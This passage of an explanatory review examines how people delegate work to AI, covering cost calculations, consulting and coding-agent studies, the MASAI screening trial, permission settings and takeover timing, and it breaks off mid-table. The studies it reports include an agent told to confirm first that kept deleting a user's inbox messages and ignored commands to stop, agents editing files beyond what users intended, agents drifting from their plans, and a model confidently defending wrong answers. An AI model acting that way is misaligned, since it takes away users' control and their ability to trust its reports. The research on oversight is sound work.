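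There is less evidence on reversibility. Four developers in the study mentioned using version control, which stores earlier states of the code, to make it easier to roll back an agent's changes. Unreleased code is among the easiest work to reverse, unlike a refund or an email to a client. Most of the developers who mentioned deployment, the step that puts software into use, wanted to keep that step themselves. This fits the reversibility explanation, although they may have had other reasons.

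Developers rarely named ease of checking as a reason to hand over a task, but their examples suggest that it matters. One found an agent very effective at fixing a bug when he could point it to a specific failing test. Another tried about 30 times to get an animated banner to look the way he wanted. Running a test shows clearly and within seconds whether the bug is fixed, but whether the banner was right depended on the developer's taste.

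Experts can write better briefs and spot more mistakes than novices, but they save less time by handing over tasks that they could do quickly themselves. Eleven of the 13 observed developers and 65 of the 99 surveyed ones said that their existing knowledge was critical to using agents well. In the field observations, nine developers working within their expertise reviewed every change the agent made. Three working outside their expertise handed over more, although they were less able to judge the agent's work. They let the agent lead the implementation and watched how the program behaved, without necessarily reading the code.

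People base their expectations of an AI on how it did on earlier tasks, as the developer did when he stopped breaking his tasks into small pieces. *Understanding Mode Switching in Human-AI Collaboration* (2025) also links shifts of control to how capable people think the AI is and how complex the decision is, though its participants were playing a game. A good record is useful only if the next task resembles the earlier ones, and people working outside their own field may not notice when it doesn't.

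Unlike the other criteria, the last one, whether the task is central to the profession, would still apply if the AI made fewer mistakes than the person. Lifshitz warned against automating a strategic recommendation to a chief executive partly because making such recommendations is a consultant's core function. Several of the developers kept final decisions for themselves, and one reviewed all of an agent's work independently because he was responsible for whatever he delivered. The criterion is partly about accountability and partly about skill, since someone who hands over the central task also loses practice at it. People can also use it to justify protecting their jobs, and none of these studies provides enough evidence to distinguish between these motives.

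### Putting a price on an error

The earlier sum for the date filter left out the errors that the developer misses. Adding them shows how several of the criteria combine.

Suppose a task takes 60 minutes by hand. Delegating it takes 5 minutes to brief the AI and 15 to check the result. The AI makes an error in 20% of cases, the check catches 80% of the errors, and each caught error costs 60 minutes to put right. The expected time is

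5 + 15 + (0.20 × 0.80 × 60) = 29.6 minutes.

In the remaining 0.20 × 0.20 = 4% of cases, an error gets through. If an undetected error does as much harm as losing L minutes of work, delegation takes the equivalent of 29.6 + 0.04L minutes. This is less than the 60 minutes needed to do the task by hand if L is below 760 minutes, or 12 hours and 40 minutes. A wrong label on a web page does far less harm than that. Refunds sent to the wrong people could easily do more, so on these figures the ticket developer was right not to delegate refunds.

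The answer depends heavily on the catch rate:

| Catch rate | Expected time spent | Chance of an undetected error | Delegation pays if an undetected error costs less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 26.0 minutes | 10% | 340 minutes |
| 80% | 29.6 minutes | 4% | 760 minutes |
| 90% | 30.8 minutes | 2% | 1,460 minutes |
| 95% | 31.4 minutes | 1% | 2,860 minutes |

Catching 95% of errors instead of 80% adds less than two minutes of expected work and nearly quadruples the loss a person can accept from a missed error. A worse check looks faster because nobody spends time repairing the errors it misses. A manager who measured only the time spent would therefore prefer the team that catches half of its errors.

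If a person skips the check, the expected time for delegation is 5 + 0.20L minutes. With an 80% catch rate, skipping is best as long as an undetected error loses less than about 154 minutes. Between 154 and 760 minutes, it is best to delegate and check, and above 760 minutes, to do the task by hand. The middle range shrinks as the check catches fewer errors. If it catches less than about 35%, it is never worth the 15 minutes, and the sensible choices are to accept the AI's work unchecked or do the task by hand. People may be uncomfortable with this because a quick check feels safer than none.

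In the same formula, the limit also depends on the AI's error rate and the person's expertise. Halving the error rate to 10% raises the limit from 760 to 1,760 minutes. At the original 20% error rate, the limit falls to 130 minutes for an expert who could do the task in 30 minutes and repair a caught error in 30, unless the expert also catches more than the 80% of errors assumed here.

The calculation assumes that people make no errors. If work done by hand contains an undetected error 2% of the time, delegating adds only 2 percentage points to the error rate, and the limit doubles to 1,520 minutes. The calculation also uses an average, which is reasonable for a developer who delegates hundreds of small tasks but less so for a surgeon or a company that could not survive one bad outcome. It leaves out the value of practice and accountability, so it cannot settle whether to hand over the core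 of a profession.

### Who decides what, and who decides how

Professionals can also divide a task with an AI instead of handing it all over or keeping it all. *Cyborgs, Centaurs and Self-Automators*, a December 2025 Harvard Business School working paper by Steven Randazzo and colleagues, describes a group of consultants who had the same task and the same AI but divided the work in very different ways. Several of the same researchers give a shorter account in the *Fortune* article *Are you a cyborg, a centaur, or a self-automator?* (Candelon, Kellogg and colleagues, 2026).

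The participants were 244 junior associates and consultants at Boston Consulting Group. They read interview notes and business data about a fictional company with three brands, and wrote a memo advising its chief executive which brand to invest in. The researchers scored the memos on whether the recommendation was correct and how persuasive it was. Participants could use GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, however they liked. The researchers recorded nearly 5,000 exchanges with the model and held follow-up interviews.

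Candelon and colleagues sort the results with two questions: who selects what needs to be done, and who identifies how to do it?

| Pattern | Who selects what | Who decides how | Share of consultants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centaur | Person | Person | 14% |
| Cyborg | Person | Largely the AI | 60% |
| Self-automator | AI | AI | 27% |
| No name | AI | Person | None |

Centaurs used the AI for limited pieces of work. One asked how to calculate a market's growth rate, got the formula and did the calculation himself in a spreadsheet. Cyborgs worked with the AI throughout, breaking the problem into parts, asking for new analyses and arguing when they disagreed with an answer. Self-automators pasted all the data into one or two prompts and accepted the output. *The Three Ways Professionals Work with AI*, from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, reports that 44% of self-automators changed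 nothing in the output and the rest made only superficial edits.

Centaurs recommended the right brand most often. Their memos were about as persuasive as the cyborgs' and more persuasive than the self-automators'. The cyborgs made errors even though many of them checked the AI's work. Some asked the AI to verify its own answer, and it justified a wrong answer confidently enough to convince them. In terms of the calculation, they spent the 15 minutes but had a low catch rate. A centaur who has worked out the growth rate in a spreadsheet can compare the AI's answer with an independent result.

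The patterns also differed in what people learned. Centaurs deepened their knowledge of business problems. Cyborgs kept theirs and became better at working with AI, and self-automators gained neither kind of skill. One exercise is a short time for expertise to grow or fade, so these findings are better evidence of what people practised than of how skilled they will be in five years. They do fit Bainbridge's argument about practice.

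The accuracy result needs more caution. Nobody assigned the consultants to a pattern, so the better analysts may have preferred to do the analysis themselves, and that group had only about 34 people (14% of 244). The result also depends on the AI producing persuasive arguments for wrong answers to this particular problem. A current model might well recommend the right brand, and the self-automators would then have been just as accurate with much less effort, though they would still have had no way of knowing that they were right.

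Lifshitz thinks the share of people who delegate fully is probably higher than 27% in office work generally, because the consultants in the study were diligent and knew that researchers were watching. She and her colleagues do not object to full delegation for routine tasks, but they object to it here because a wrong recommendation could have serious consequences. Over a quarter of the consultants did it anyway, which suggests that people do not always follow the criteria they endorse in interviews when they are using AI under a deadline.

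### Allocation on trial

People change how they divide work with AI, as the ticket developer did after the midnight bug. *A Human-in-Control Model* (Afiouni and Pinsonneault, 2026) explains such changes as workers' attempts to preserve their sense of personal control.

In their model, a worker's response depends on "contextual congruence", meaning whether the worker's preference for delegating matches what the workplace encourages or allows. One lawyer may want to hand over first drafts at a firm that forbids it, while another may want to write them herself at a firm that expects everyone to use AI. Both have to adapt, but the first lawyer's problem is easy to overlook because nobody has imposed a new technology on him.

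The model has four adaptation pathways through which workers negotiate how much direct control of a task they keep and how much the AI gets. Each pathway combines "primary" and "secondary" control processes differently. Psychologists generally use primary control to mean changing one's circumstances and secondary control to mean adjusting oneself to them. The second lawyer might exercise primary control by persuading her firm to exempt certain documents, or secondary control by coming to see editing as the more valuable part of her work. Depending on the pathway, workers maintain, restore or enhance their sense of control.

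*Human-in-Control* (Afiouni and Pinsonneault, 2023) presents an earlier version of the model that shows more clearly why an allocation is provisional. In this version, workers judge whether delegation will succeed based on their trust in the AI's ability and their direct control over the task. Their responses then range from expansive to disengaging. The resulting states are temporary because feedback can lead workers to recalibrate. Both versions are theoretical, so they do not show how many workers respond in each way, but they do explain why two people with the same AI and the same record of errors might divide the work differently.

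*Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI* (Chiatti, Matteucci and Schiaffonati, 2026) measured, trial by trial, how willing people were to hand over a task to an AI. The 56 volunteers, from the Politecnico di Milano, had an average age of 24. Most studied computer science and engineering, and the rest studied other branches of engineering. Each watched seven short videos of everyday activities and answered a question about the order of events, such as what a person did after picking up a blanket. They then saw an answer that they believed came from an AI, rated their trust in the system from 0 to 4, and said what they would do with a similar task in future. Some of the answers did come from an AI model, and others were the correct answers from the video collection.

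In the 392 trials, participants chose to use the AI and verify its output in 230 cases (58.7%), to reject its help in 114 (29.1%) and to delegate fully in 48 (12.2%). These options correspond to the three ranges in the calculation, and most people chose the middle one even when they were satisfied with the AI. In 79% of the 217 trials with a trust rating of 3 or 4, participants verified the AI's output or rejected its help. Even at the highest rating, they chose to verify 37 times and to delegate fully 27 times.

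Trust still made a large difference. When a person's trust was one point above their own average, their odds of choosing a stronger form of delegation were about 15 times as high. Because this compares people with themselves, the fact that some are more trusting than others cannot explain it. After Chiatti and colleagues adjusted for reported trust, the odds also rose by about 22% with each successive task. At that rate, they would more than triple between the first task and the seventh, although the estimate is uncertain. Participants may have grown used to the AI, learned the task or become tired.

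Participants did not actually delegate anything. Their choices had no effect on the next trial, and they lost nothing if the AI was wrong. They also did not have to do any verification, just as a developer who ticks "use with verification" in a survey has not yet spent 15 minutes checking. The option covers anything from glancing at one part of the video to answering the question again from scratch, and these would catch errors at very different rates. The experiment therefore shows that technically trained students think of checking as the normal condition for using AI, but not that professionals check.

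### Sorting cases instead of tasks

All these people decided whether to hand over whole tasks. The developer, for example, kept all work on refunds, including changes that carried no risk, because some refund changes were dangerous. An organisation that handles many similar cases can instead divide a single task case by case. *A Task-Driven Human-AI Collaboration* (2025), which argues that the characteristics of a task should determine the AI's role, cites a model in which AI screens low-risk patients and gives a second opinion on high-risk ones.

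The largest test of allocation by case is the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial, or MASAI, in Sweden's breast-screening programme. Normally two radiologists read each woman's X-ray images. In the AI group, software first gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. The score determined how many radiologists read a woman's images, but the software never cleared her by itself.

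Enrolment ran from April 2021 to December 2022, according to Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026). An interim analysis of the first 80,033 women found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 with AI support and 5.1 without. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, notes that this difference fell just short of statistical significance. The later analysis of detection found 6.4 per 1,000 with AI support and 5.0 without. Detection was 29% higher, and radiologists had 44% less reading work (*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*). The reduction in reading work lowers the average from two readings per woman to about 1.1.

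Finding more cancers at screening does not prove that the screening is better, because some of them might never have caused harm. The final analysis therefore measured the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screenings and which are a fairly direct measure of what screening missed. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026) published the results in *The Lancet* in January 2026, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*. HealthDay's *AI supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate* (2026) reports that, among 105,934 randomised women, the rate was 1.55 per 1,000 with AI support and 1.76 without.

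That is 12% lower, or about 11 fewer women out of 53,000. The difference was not statistically significant, but the trial was designed to show that the new arrangement was not meaningfully worse, and it did. Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening finds, was significantly higher with AI support. Specificity, the share of healthy women it correctly clears, was 98.5% in both groups. The AI group also had 21% fewer large interval tumours.

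The radiologists also used the software as decision support while they read, so the trial cannot separate the benefit of sending the right images to a second reader from the benefit of that assistance. It still shows that a well-designed allocation can remove nearly half of the human readings without increasing the number of missed cancers. This evidence is much stronger than any available for software development or consulting.

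MASAI also comes close to the combination that no consultant chose, in which the AI selects what needs attention and people decide how to do the work. It differs from letting a chatbot make that selection because people set the rule in advance, including the score of 10 needed for a second reader, and tested the result on a large population.

That decision can become outdated when the software changes. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading of mammograms* applied two versions of the same product to past examinations. Among cancers that screening had found, the older version, which MASAI used, gave the top score to 87.1%, and the newer one gave it to 93.5%. Under MASAI's rule, the share of these cancers going to a single reader would fall from 12.9% to 6.5%. Both versions gave the top score to only about 45% of interval cancers, so more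 than half of those would have had a single reader with either version.

Few professions can copy this arrangement directly. Radiologists read many similar images, and later diagnoses reveal many of the mistakes, whereas a developer's next task may resemble none of the last hundred. Clinical coding, in which staff translate medical records into standard codes, is a better candidate. *Prescribing Partnership* proposes adjusting what is delegated according to how uncertain the AI is and how critical the task is. In its tests, the combined system scored 0.82 on F1, a measure of accuracy that penalises both wrong and missing codes, against 0.74 in the comparison, with 45% less effort. The approach needs an AI that is less certain when it is more likely to be wrong, which is hard to achieve, as the confident wrong answers given to the cyborgs show.

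### Allocation by algorithm

If software can decide how many people read an X-ray, it might also decide who does each piece of work in a project. Pelechano, Mestre and colleagues (2026), in *HAAS*, built a system that does this for software engineering and manufacturing. It rates each piece of work from 0 to 1 on five dimensions and combines them into a score for how well it suits an AI:

suitability = 0.35 × repetitiveness + 0.25 × technical depth + 0.20 × (1 − creativity) + 0.10 × (1 − ambiguity) + 0.10 × (1 − human interaction).

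An interview with a client scores 0.23 and boilerplate code scores 0.76. HAAS then chooses among five arrangements: the person works alone, the person leads with AI assistance, the two work as peers, the AI leads and the person validates, or the AI works alone. The organisation's rules come first and can, for example, reserve a regulatory review for a person. Within those rules, a learning algorithm tries different arrangements and gradually favours those that produce good results. In judging results, it gives worker well-being a weight of 40%, quality 30%, time 20% and cost 10%.

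Like the developers' list, the formula favours repetitive tasks and penalises ambiguous ones. It differs on technical depth, which HAAS defines as the domain expertise needed to do the work competently. In the formula, more depth makes a task more suitable for the AI, whereas 15 of the 17 developers who mentioned business logic or domain knowledge thought such work unsuitable. Pelechano and colleagues point to AI's strength on well-structured technical problems, while the developers were often thinking of unwritten knowledge about a particular business. Both can be right, but a single score for "depth" does not distinguish between these kinds of expertise. The formula also leaves out stakes, which HAAS takes into account only through its rules.

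Pelechano and colleagues simulated five levels of rule strictness. In the standard software scenario, having no rules led to the lowest cost per feature, 161, compared with 244 under the strictest rules. In the standard manufacturing scenario, fairly strict rules were best. Across eight scenarios, having no rules was best in four and fairly strict rules were best in the other four. When the two standard simulations ran for twice as long, moderate rules did better than no rules in both.

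No people took part, so these results follow from the simulation's assumptions. In the software scenario, a person costs €50 an hour and the AI €2, and a person working alone produces much lower quality than the AI. Unsurprisingly, giving everything to the AI was the most efficient strategy in every scenario. The simulation is more useful for showing how rules interact. One sample rule, a safety exception for workers who can no longer work, gives a task entirely to the AI if the worker's fatigue rises above 0.90. Under the strictest software rules, which require the most human involvement, average fatigue reached 0.96. An organisation that combined those rules with the exception could tire its supervisors enough to trigger it, leaving the AI to work unsupervised.

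## Setting limits and agreeing a plan before the AI starts

Before an agent starts work, the person using it can give it instructions, restrict what it can reach, withhold certain data, set points where it must stop and ask, and agree a plan with it. Only some of these controls are enforced. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway, and did not stop when she told it to. Nothing enforced the ticket developer's list of files either.

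An enforced limit holds even if the agent misreads or ignores its instructions. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, mention GitHub's coding agent, which can save its work to a separate branch of the code but cannot write directly to the main version. Someone has to move the changes into the main version, which creates a stopping point the agent cannot skip.

### How 17 developers oversee their agents

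Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced users of coding agents for about an hour each in July and August 2025. Thirteen had programmed for at least seven years, and 12 used agents every day. Twelve worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. The researchers had not intended to rely so heavily on Microsoft staff, but confidentiality agreements made people at other firms reluctant to talk. The paper groups the participants' practices into four forms of oversight: control in advance, joint planning, real-time monitoring and later review. This division into stages comes partly from the interview questions, because the researchers asked what people did before, during and after an agent's work.

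Developers controlled agents in advance through settings and standing instructions. One kept a list of things the agent must never delete. Another constantly revised a file that explained the project to the agent, and called it his most important asset. Others kept the default settings. Several felt they had little control over how the agent worked, perhaps because most of them relied on the prompt for each task instead of standing instructions. One could change little because another team had set up his agent. Developers also lacked information about what happened to the data they sent, including customer data.

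Developers drafted plans with the agent, questioned its choices and broke large tasks into pieces they could test separately. When a plan kept failing to capture what he wanted, one developer wrote the crucial code himself and gave it to the agent to build on. The hard part was knowing how much to spell out. One developer gave the example of a trip from X to Y with a break at T. An agent may simply add T to the route, even though the program needs a new setting for how long to stop there. Another said he could not turn the bits of an idea into a coherent story in the 15 seconds it takes to write a prompt.

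Developers rarely monitored agents in real time. The researchers think this is because developers had already split the work into small tasks, which an agent typically finished within a minute. When developers did watch, they looked for rough signs of trouble, such as an unusually long run. They could not rely on the agent's explanations of its actions. Correcting an agent halfway through worked badly, and one developer preferred to stop it, rewrite the prompt and start again.

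The developers talked most about later review. One read every line of a change to an existing product because colleagues would rely on him to know how the code worked, but developers were happy to let the agent run freely on prototypes. Review was slow because they had not written the code, and one developer spent a long time working out how to change a font size. They also had to review the code again after every repair, since the agent might have altered something else.

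The four shortcuts in the study all concern reviewing the agent's work afterwards. Developers treated the agent's plan as a faithful account of what it had done, took passing tests as proof that the code was correct, skimmed the output for anything odd, and trusted the agent when the work was beyond their own knowledge. One released a feature written in Go, a programming language he had not known a month earlier. He had reviewed every line, and they "looked legit" to him. Another felt safer when two different agents gave similar answers.

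Dhanorkar and colleagues call these shortcuts necessary adaptations, not laziness. That seems fair, but some catch far more mistakes than others. A test at least runs the code, whereas a plan is written before the code, so reviewing it cannot reveal mistakes in the code.

Twelve of the 17 developers shared an employer, and most worked at firms where the cost of running agents hardly mattered. They also gave agents small tasks. The finding that people seldom monitor an agent will probably become outdated soonest, because people can miss more in a run of several hours than in one of 40 seconds.

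### Who decides what to build and how

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers far more work in much less detail. It draws on about 400,000 sessions in which about 235,000 people used Claude Code, the company's coding agent, between October 2025 and April 2026. An AI model listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each one to the person or the agent. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as which approach to take and what counts as done, and about 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change and which commands to run.

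A plan therefore mostly records decisions that people already make. Permissions apply to files and commands. The agent chooses these about 80% of the time, so permissions cover the part of the work that people otherwise control least.

The agent also takes more actions per prompt when it makes more of the decisions. It took about 8 when the person made over 80% of the execution decisions, and about 16 when the agent made over 80% of the planning decisions.

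Anthropic rated each person's expertise in the task on a five-point scale. An accountant who has never programmed counts as an expert if she knows exactly which rules a script must apply. A typical novice's prompt led to about five actions and 600 words of output, and an expert's to about 12 actions and 3,200 words. These figures measure how much work the AI does after each prompt, not who made the decisions. Experts may keep as much of the planning as novices do and hand over longer stretches of execution.

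Much of the gap between novices and experts has other causes. After Anthropic adjusted for the kind of work, its estimated value, the person's occupation, the month and the model, each step up the scale added about 9% more actions. That compounds to roughly 40% more from novice to expert, compared with 140% before the adjustment. The rating also depends partly on how precisely people word their instructions, so it is almost bound to have some link with how far the agent gets.

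Expertise was also associated with better results. Among sessions rated intermediate or higher, 28 to 33% ended in success with firm evidence, such as passing tests, compared with 15% for novices. Most of the gain came between novice and intermediate, which suggests that people can direct an agent well without being leading experts. However, Anthropic could not see whether anyone used the code afterward, and it was studying its own product with its own model.

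### What people think they have allowed

Salerno and colleagues studied how software practitioners decide what an agent may do. They interviewed 18 people between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. In the survey, 73% said they fully understood what their agents did, but almost half of the interviewees, who had more room to explain, described only partial understanding or none. People were confident about what they could see, such as changed files and logs, but much less confident about how the agent made decisions or used their data. Even in the survey, 63% had doubts about whether agents were doing what they claimed.

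Their answers about particular permissions were fairly consistent:

| Request or condition | Response | Share of respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only access | More likely to allow | 98% |
| Work in a controlled or isolated environment | More likely to allow | 82% |
| Access with clear bounds | More likely to allow | 81% |
| Deleting files | Less likely to allow | 69% |
| An action that does not fit the task | Less likely to allow | 67% |
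| Access to sensitive data | Would never allow | 62% |
| Access to email or other personal information | Would never allow | 59% |
| Administrator ("root") access to the machine | Would never allow | 56% |

People considered whether they could undo the action, as well as its risk and its fit with the task. One interviewee relied on backups and version control to recover from mistakes, but still preferred to do any justified deletion personally. Trust in the tool or its vendor made 57% of respondents more willing to grant permission. Habit also mattered, since a third said they had become less careful about requests over time.

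Nearly everyone was comfortable with read-only access, which is hard to reconcile with the refusal to share sensitive data. An agent that can read a folder can read the customer records in it, and may send what it reads to the company that runs the model. One interviewee avoided this problem by not using an agent at all for work that involved sensitive data.

In several interviews, practitioners had given an agent broader permissions than they intended. One gave an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change one project, and it changed others too. Another gave an agent full permission, and it created extra files and edited the README, the document that introduces a project. Neither agent exceeded its permissions, but the practitioners had meant to allow only what the task needed.

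Refusals can also rule out less than people think. One interviewee refused several of an agent's requests while debugging. The agent then stopped asking but kept working, and the interviewee could not tell whether its new approach respected the refusals. Salerno and colleagues point out that someone who refuses to let an agent read a password file may mean only that file, or may want the agent to avoid anything that requires the password. Most permission prompts don't let users specify which they mean.

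These accounts come from interviews. The researchers did not compare people's beliefs with their settings or logs, so the study cannot show how often the two differ.

### Narrow or broad permissions

Narrow permissions would have prevented the unwanted changes to the other projects. They also limit the damage from mistakes that nobody foresaw. But they interrupt the user, because the agent needs approval whenever the task takes it outside the limits. One interviewee said that having to click something every 10 seconds defeated the point of being faster.

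For much of this work, a good compromise is to let the agent run code and edit files freely in an isolated environment, where it cannot reach anything valuable. Several interviewees worked this way. This approach suits the date filter better than a task that needs live customer data or has to change a running service.

More than half of the survey respondents wanted finer control over permissions than they had. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) compared 21 proposed permission systems with five commercial agents and found sizeable gaps in usability, transparency and user control. Commercial products often make people choose between approving actions by hand and letting a model decide for them.

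### Rules or case-by-case approval

A rule set in advance should have an advantage over a prompt, because the person decides once, while no half-finished task is on hold until they answer. Yan tested this with 113 people who did not work in software. Each supervised a simulated agent through a day of 18 actions, such as booking a ride to the airport. Seven went beyond what the task required, for example buying a lounge pass or reading private messages.

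One group approved or refused every action, and another saw only the actions a model flagged. A third group began by choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

The people who set rules blocked about 40% of the unrequested actions, compared with 60% for those who judged every action and 54% for those with the model's help. The difference between the 40% and 54% rates was not statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. The people who set rules had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which left most of the decisions for later. When the agent asked, they approved 67% of the unrequested actions, while those who judged everything approved 40%. They may have assumed that their rules already covered the dangerous requests, but the experiment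 cannot confirm that. They saw an average of 10.9 prompts instead of 18, but did not reliably save time once Yan included the time spent setting the rules.

The "never" rules stopped all 31 unrequested actions they covered. But a rule against spending money would also have stopped the ride to the airport, which the task required, so "ask" was often a sensible choice. The task required actions in every category except reading private information, where people chose "never" more often than in the other three categories combined.

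This suggests using rules to forbid actions that would be wrong in any task, such as taking administrator access, and requiring case-by-case approval for actions that are acceptable only in some tasks. Professionals might set firmer rules than Yan's participants, who had no real money or data at stake.

Rules also need software that applies them correctly. Yan built a program that sorts an agent's tools into categories by their descriptions. In a test of "never" rules, the program failed to block 14% of the tools it should have.

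### Detailed or loose plans

Some developers now write a full specification before an agent produces any code. *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced* (2026) contrasts this with vibe coding, in which the developer's intentions are lost when the chat session ends and colleagues cannot review them. An agent can help draft a specification in minutes, which largely answers the old objection that writing one takes too long.

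According to *An Exploratory Study of Agent Plans for Agentic AI Coding Tools* (2026), plan files in open-source projects most often contain the steps, the files involved and the tests, and a plan that lacks any of these is probably too vague. One developer in *The Work Behind Delegation* wrote a "change contract" that also listed what the agent must not touch. Another had two models draft plans, then asked the better model to merge them and the other to check the result.

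Felder, Cena and Chen (2026), in *Waypoint*, interviewed 10 software practitioners about when planning is worthwhile. The practitioners often sent small changes straight to the agent, since planning could slow them down. They planned more for large features, unfamiliar systems and sensitive components. One practitioner had skipped plans early on and ended up with a set of changes too large to review.

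A detailed plan helps only if someone reads it, and six of the 10 skimmed plans, limited the time they spent on them or approved them without proper review. One spent less than five minutes on a plan but read the resulting code line by line. Another barely reviewed the code because the plan had already covered it. Either approach might work, but someone who skims the plan expecting to review the code, then skims the code because the plan looked fine, hasn't properly checked either.

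A detailed plan can also be wrong, even when it is worded confidently. One plan was impossible to carry out because it didn't account for a network restriction that another team had documented deep in its own wiki. Felder and colleagues cite an analysis of 16,991 agent runs in which good plans helped agents resolve more problems, but agents with poor plans did worse than those with no plan. The agents also frequently departed from their plans, so developers can't rely on a plan as a record of what the agent did.

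Felder and colleagues then built a tool that separates a plan's assumptions from the evidence for them and attaches a test to each stage. Sixteen participants planned one feature with the tool and another with their agent's ordinary planning mode. With the tool, they felt more in control and more of their comments were about what the software should do and how to verify it, but they also took longer. The extra time is reasonable for a change to the refund system, but probably not for a date filter.

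### Stages that should stay with people

Permissions and plans let people hand over any stage of a task. Lehle and Kaesmayr (2026), in *To Boldly Go Where AI Must Not Go Alone*, argue that some stages of expert work, which they call "non-delegable junctures", should never be open to delegation. At such a stage, people create the standards for doing the work well, and handing the stage over to an AI would destroy those standards.

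Their example is qualitative content analysis, in which researchers sort passages of text, such as interview answers, into categories. People must decide which concepts and background knowledge are relevant, choose which categories to accept, change or reject, and discuss the finished categories with the people studied or with colleagues. An agent may propose categories and later apply the agreed ones.

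Software would enforce this division. One agent helps develop the categories and a separate agent applies them. The second agent cannot start until the system has a record of the discussion, and neither agent can alter the background knowledge. Lehle and Kaesmayr see relying on people to stay alert as the basic weakness of monitoring, and this arrangement avoids it.

Lehle and Kaesmayr intend their argument to hold however capable agents become. It is most convincing for the discussion stage, because an AI's opinion of the categories cannot replace asking the people whose answers the categories describe. It is less convincing for choosing the categories, where the standard is whether someone can defend them by argument. A researcher might be able to adopt an AI's proposed set unchanged and defend it well. The software also cannot detect whether the person who signs off a stage has thought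 about it, so an operator who presses a button by reflex could satisfy it. Lehle and Kaesmayr have not tested the design with practitioners.

### Planning for people to step in at an airport

An organisation also has to decide in advance who will take over when the automation fails. For *Disentangling Innovation Practices in Automation-Adopting Organizations*, Gomez-Beldarrain, Alfrink and colleagues (2026) interviewed nine members of the innovation department at Amsterdam Airport Schiphol. The airport wants the area where aircraft move and park to be fully autonomous by 2050, and its projects include self-driving buses, baggage vehicles and wheelchairs.

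The department usually proves that a technology works before it designs a "concept of operation", which specifies who does what, including during disruptions. One interviewee explained that detailed planning with many experts would be wasted if the technology turned out to be unsuitable. But by the time the department designs the concept, the airport has usually settled on a type of system aimed at full autonomy. Gomez-Beldarrain and colleagues found that the airport could rarely make meaningful changes at that point, so workers had to compensate for the system's limitations. Some interviewees agreed that the department considered these matters too late.

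Fallback plans varied. Twenty-six employees had learned to use the wheelchair and reset it after a malfunction. Another interviewee thought a fallback might be necessary only if the technology was not "proven enough". Workers act as safety operators during trials, but the department expects to replace them with automation afterwards.

The study covers one airport, which helped fund it, and the lead researcher was embedded in the department. The researchers did not interview the ground workers who would have to take over. Even so, one of the trials shows why it is risky to assume that a proven system needs no fallback. An autonomous baggage vehicle coped with falling snow but stopped at roadside snowbanks that an ordinary driver would have passed. A longer trial would uncover more such problems, but never all of them. If Bainbridge is right, workers will also be less prepared to deal with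 these problems as they become rarer.

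## Watching, interrupting and taking over

Even with a good plan, someone sometimes has to take over while the machine is working. A takeover has four steps: noticing a reason to step in, working out what is happening, taking authority from the machine, and confirming that the machine no longer has it. When the ticket developer's agent strayed from the plan, she stopped it first and worked out why afterwards.

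She could leave the understanding until after the stop because half-finished code does no harm while it sits on her computer. A moving machine gives people less time. If it can't simply stop, a takeover succeeds only if

time to notice + time to understand + time to transfer and confirm control + time to act < time until harm.

Suppose a robot will hit a wall in 10 seconds. Its operator takes 4 seconds to notice, 4 to read the map, 1 to take control and 2 to steer away. Each step is quick, but together they take 11 seconds, which is too long. If the robot has a brake, the operator needs only 5 seconds, 4 to notice and 1 to press a button, and can read the map afterwards. A safe way to pause therefore helps much more than a slightly faster operator.

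A switch of control that only the person can start depends on them watching, and one that only the AI can start depends on it recognising that it is in difficulty, which it won't do if it is confidently wrong. In a mixed-initiative system, where either can start a switch, each can catch what the other misses, but they can also disagree about who should be in charge. A switch can involve a single decision, as when an agent asks the person which of two designs to use and keeps control of the rest of the task.

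### Approving less and interrupting more

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) used millions of interactions to study when people step in. Some came from Claude Code, where the company can follow a whole session. The rest came from its public API, which customers use to build their own products on its models, and there it could examine only single actions. An AI model classified the interactions because privacy rules prevented the researchers from reading the sessions themselves.

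People with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions used full automatic approval, which lets the agent act without asking permission, in about 20% of sessions. Among people with 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Interruptions rose as well. Users with around 10 sessions interrupted 5% of turns, and more experienced users about 9%. (A turn runs from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is cut off.)

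Anthropic interprets these trends as a change in how users supervise the agent. New users approve each action, so they can refuse a bad one before it happens and rarely need to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. Anthropic therefore takes the rise in interruptions as a sign of active monitoring.

The study also gives other explanations, mostly in a footnote. Experienced users may bring harder tasks, which need more human input whether or not anyone is watching more closely. Claude Code also asks for approval by default, so some of the change may just reflect people adjusting the settings to their preferences. And from the start, people who reach 750 sessions may have differed from those who gave up after 20, a possibility the published comparison doesn't rule out.

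The harder-task explanation matters most because it could reverse the conclusion. Suppose 10 of every 100 turns go wrong for a new user, who interrupts 5 of those 10. This user interrupts 5% of all turns and catches 50% of the bad ones. An experienced user with harder tasks might have 30 of every 100 turns go wrong and interrupt 9 of those. The experienced user interrupts more often, at 9% of all turns, but catches a smaller share of the bad ones, at 30%. To tell better monitoring from harder work, researchers would need to compare tasks of similar difficulty and know how many turns deserved an interruption.

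The reasons for stopping give some help. Anthropic had its model group the reasons in samples of 500,000 interruptions and 500,000 completed turns. The most common were:

| Why the agent stopped | Share | Why the person interrupted | Share |
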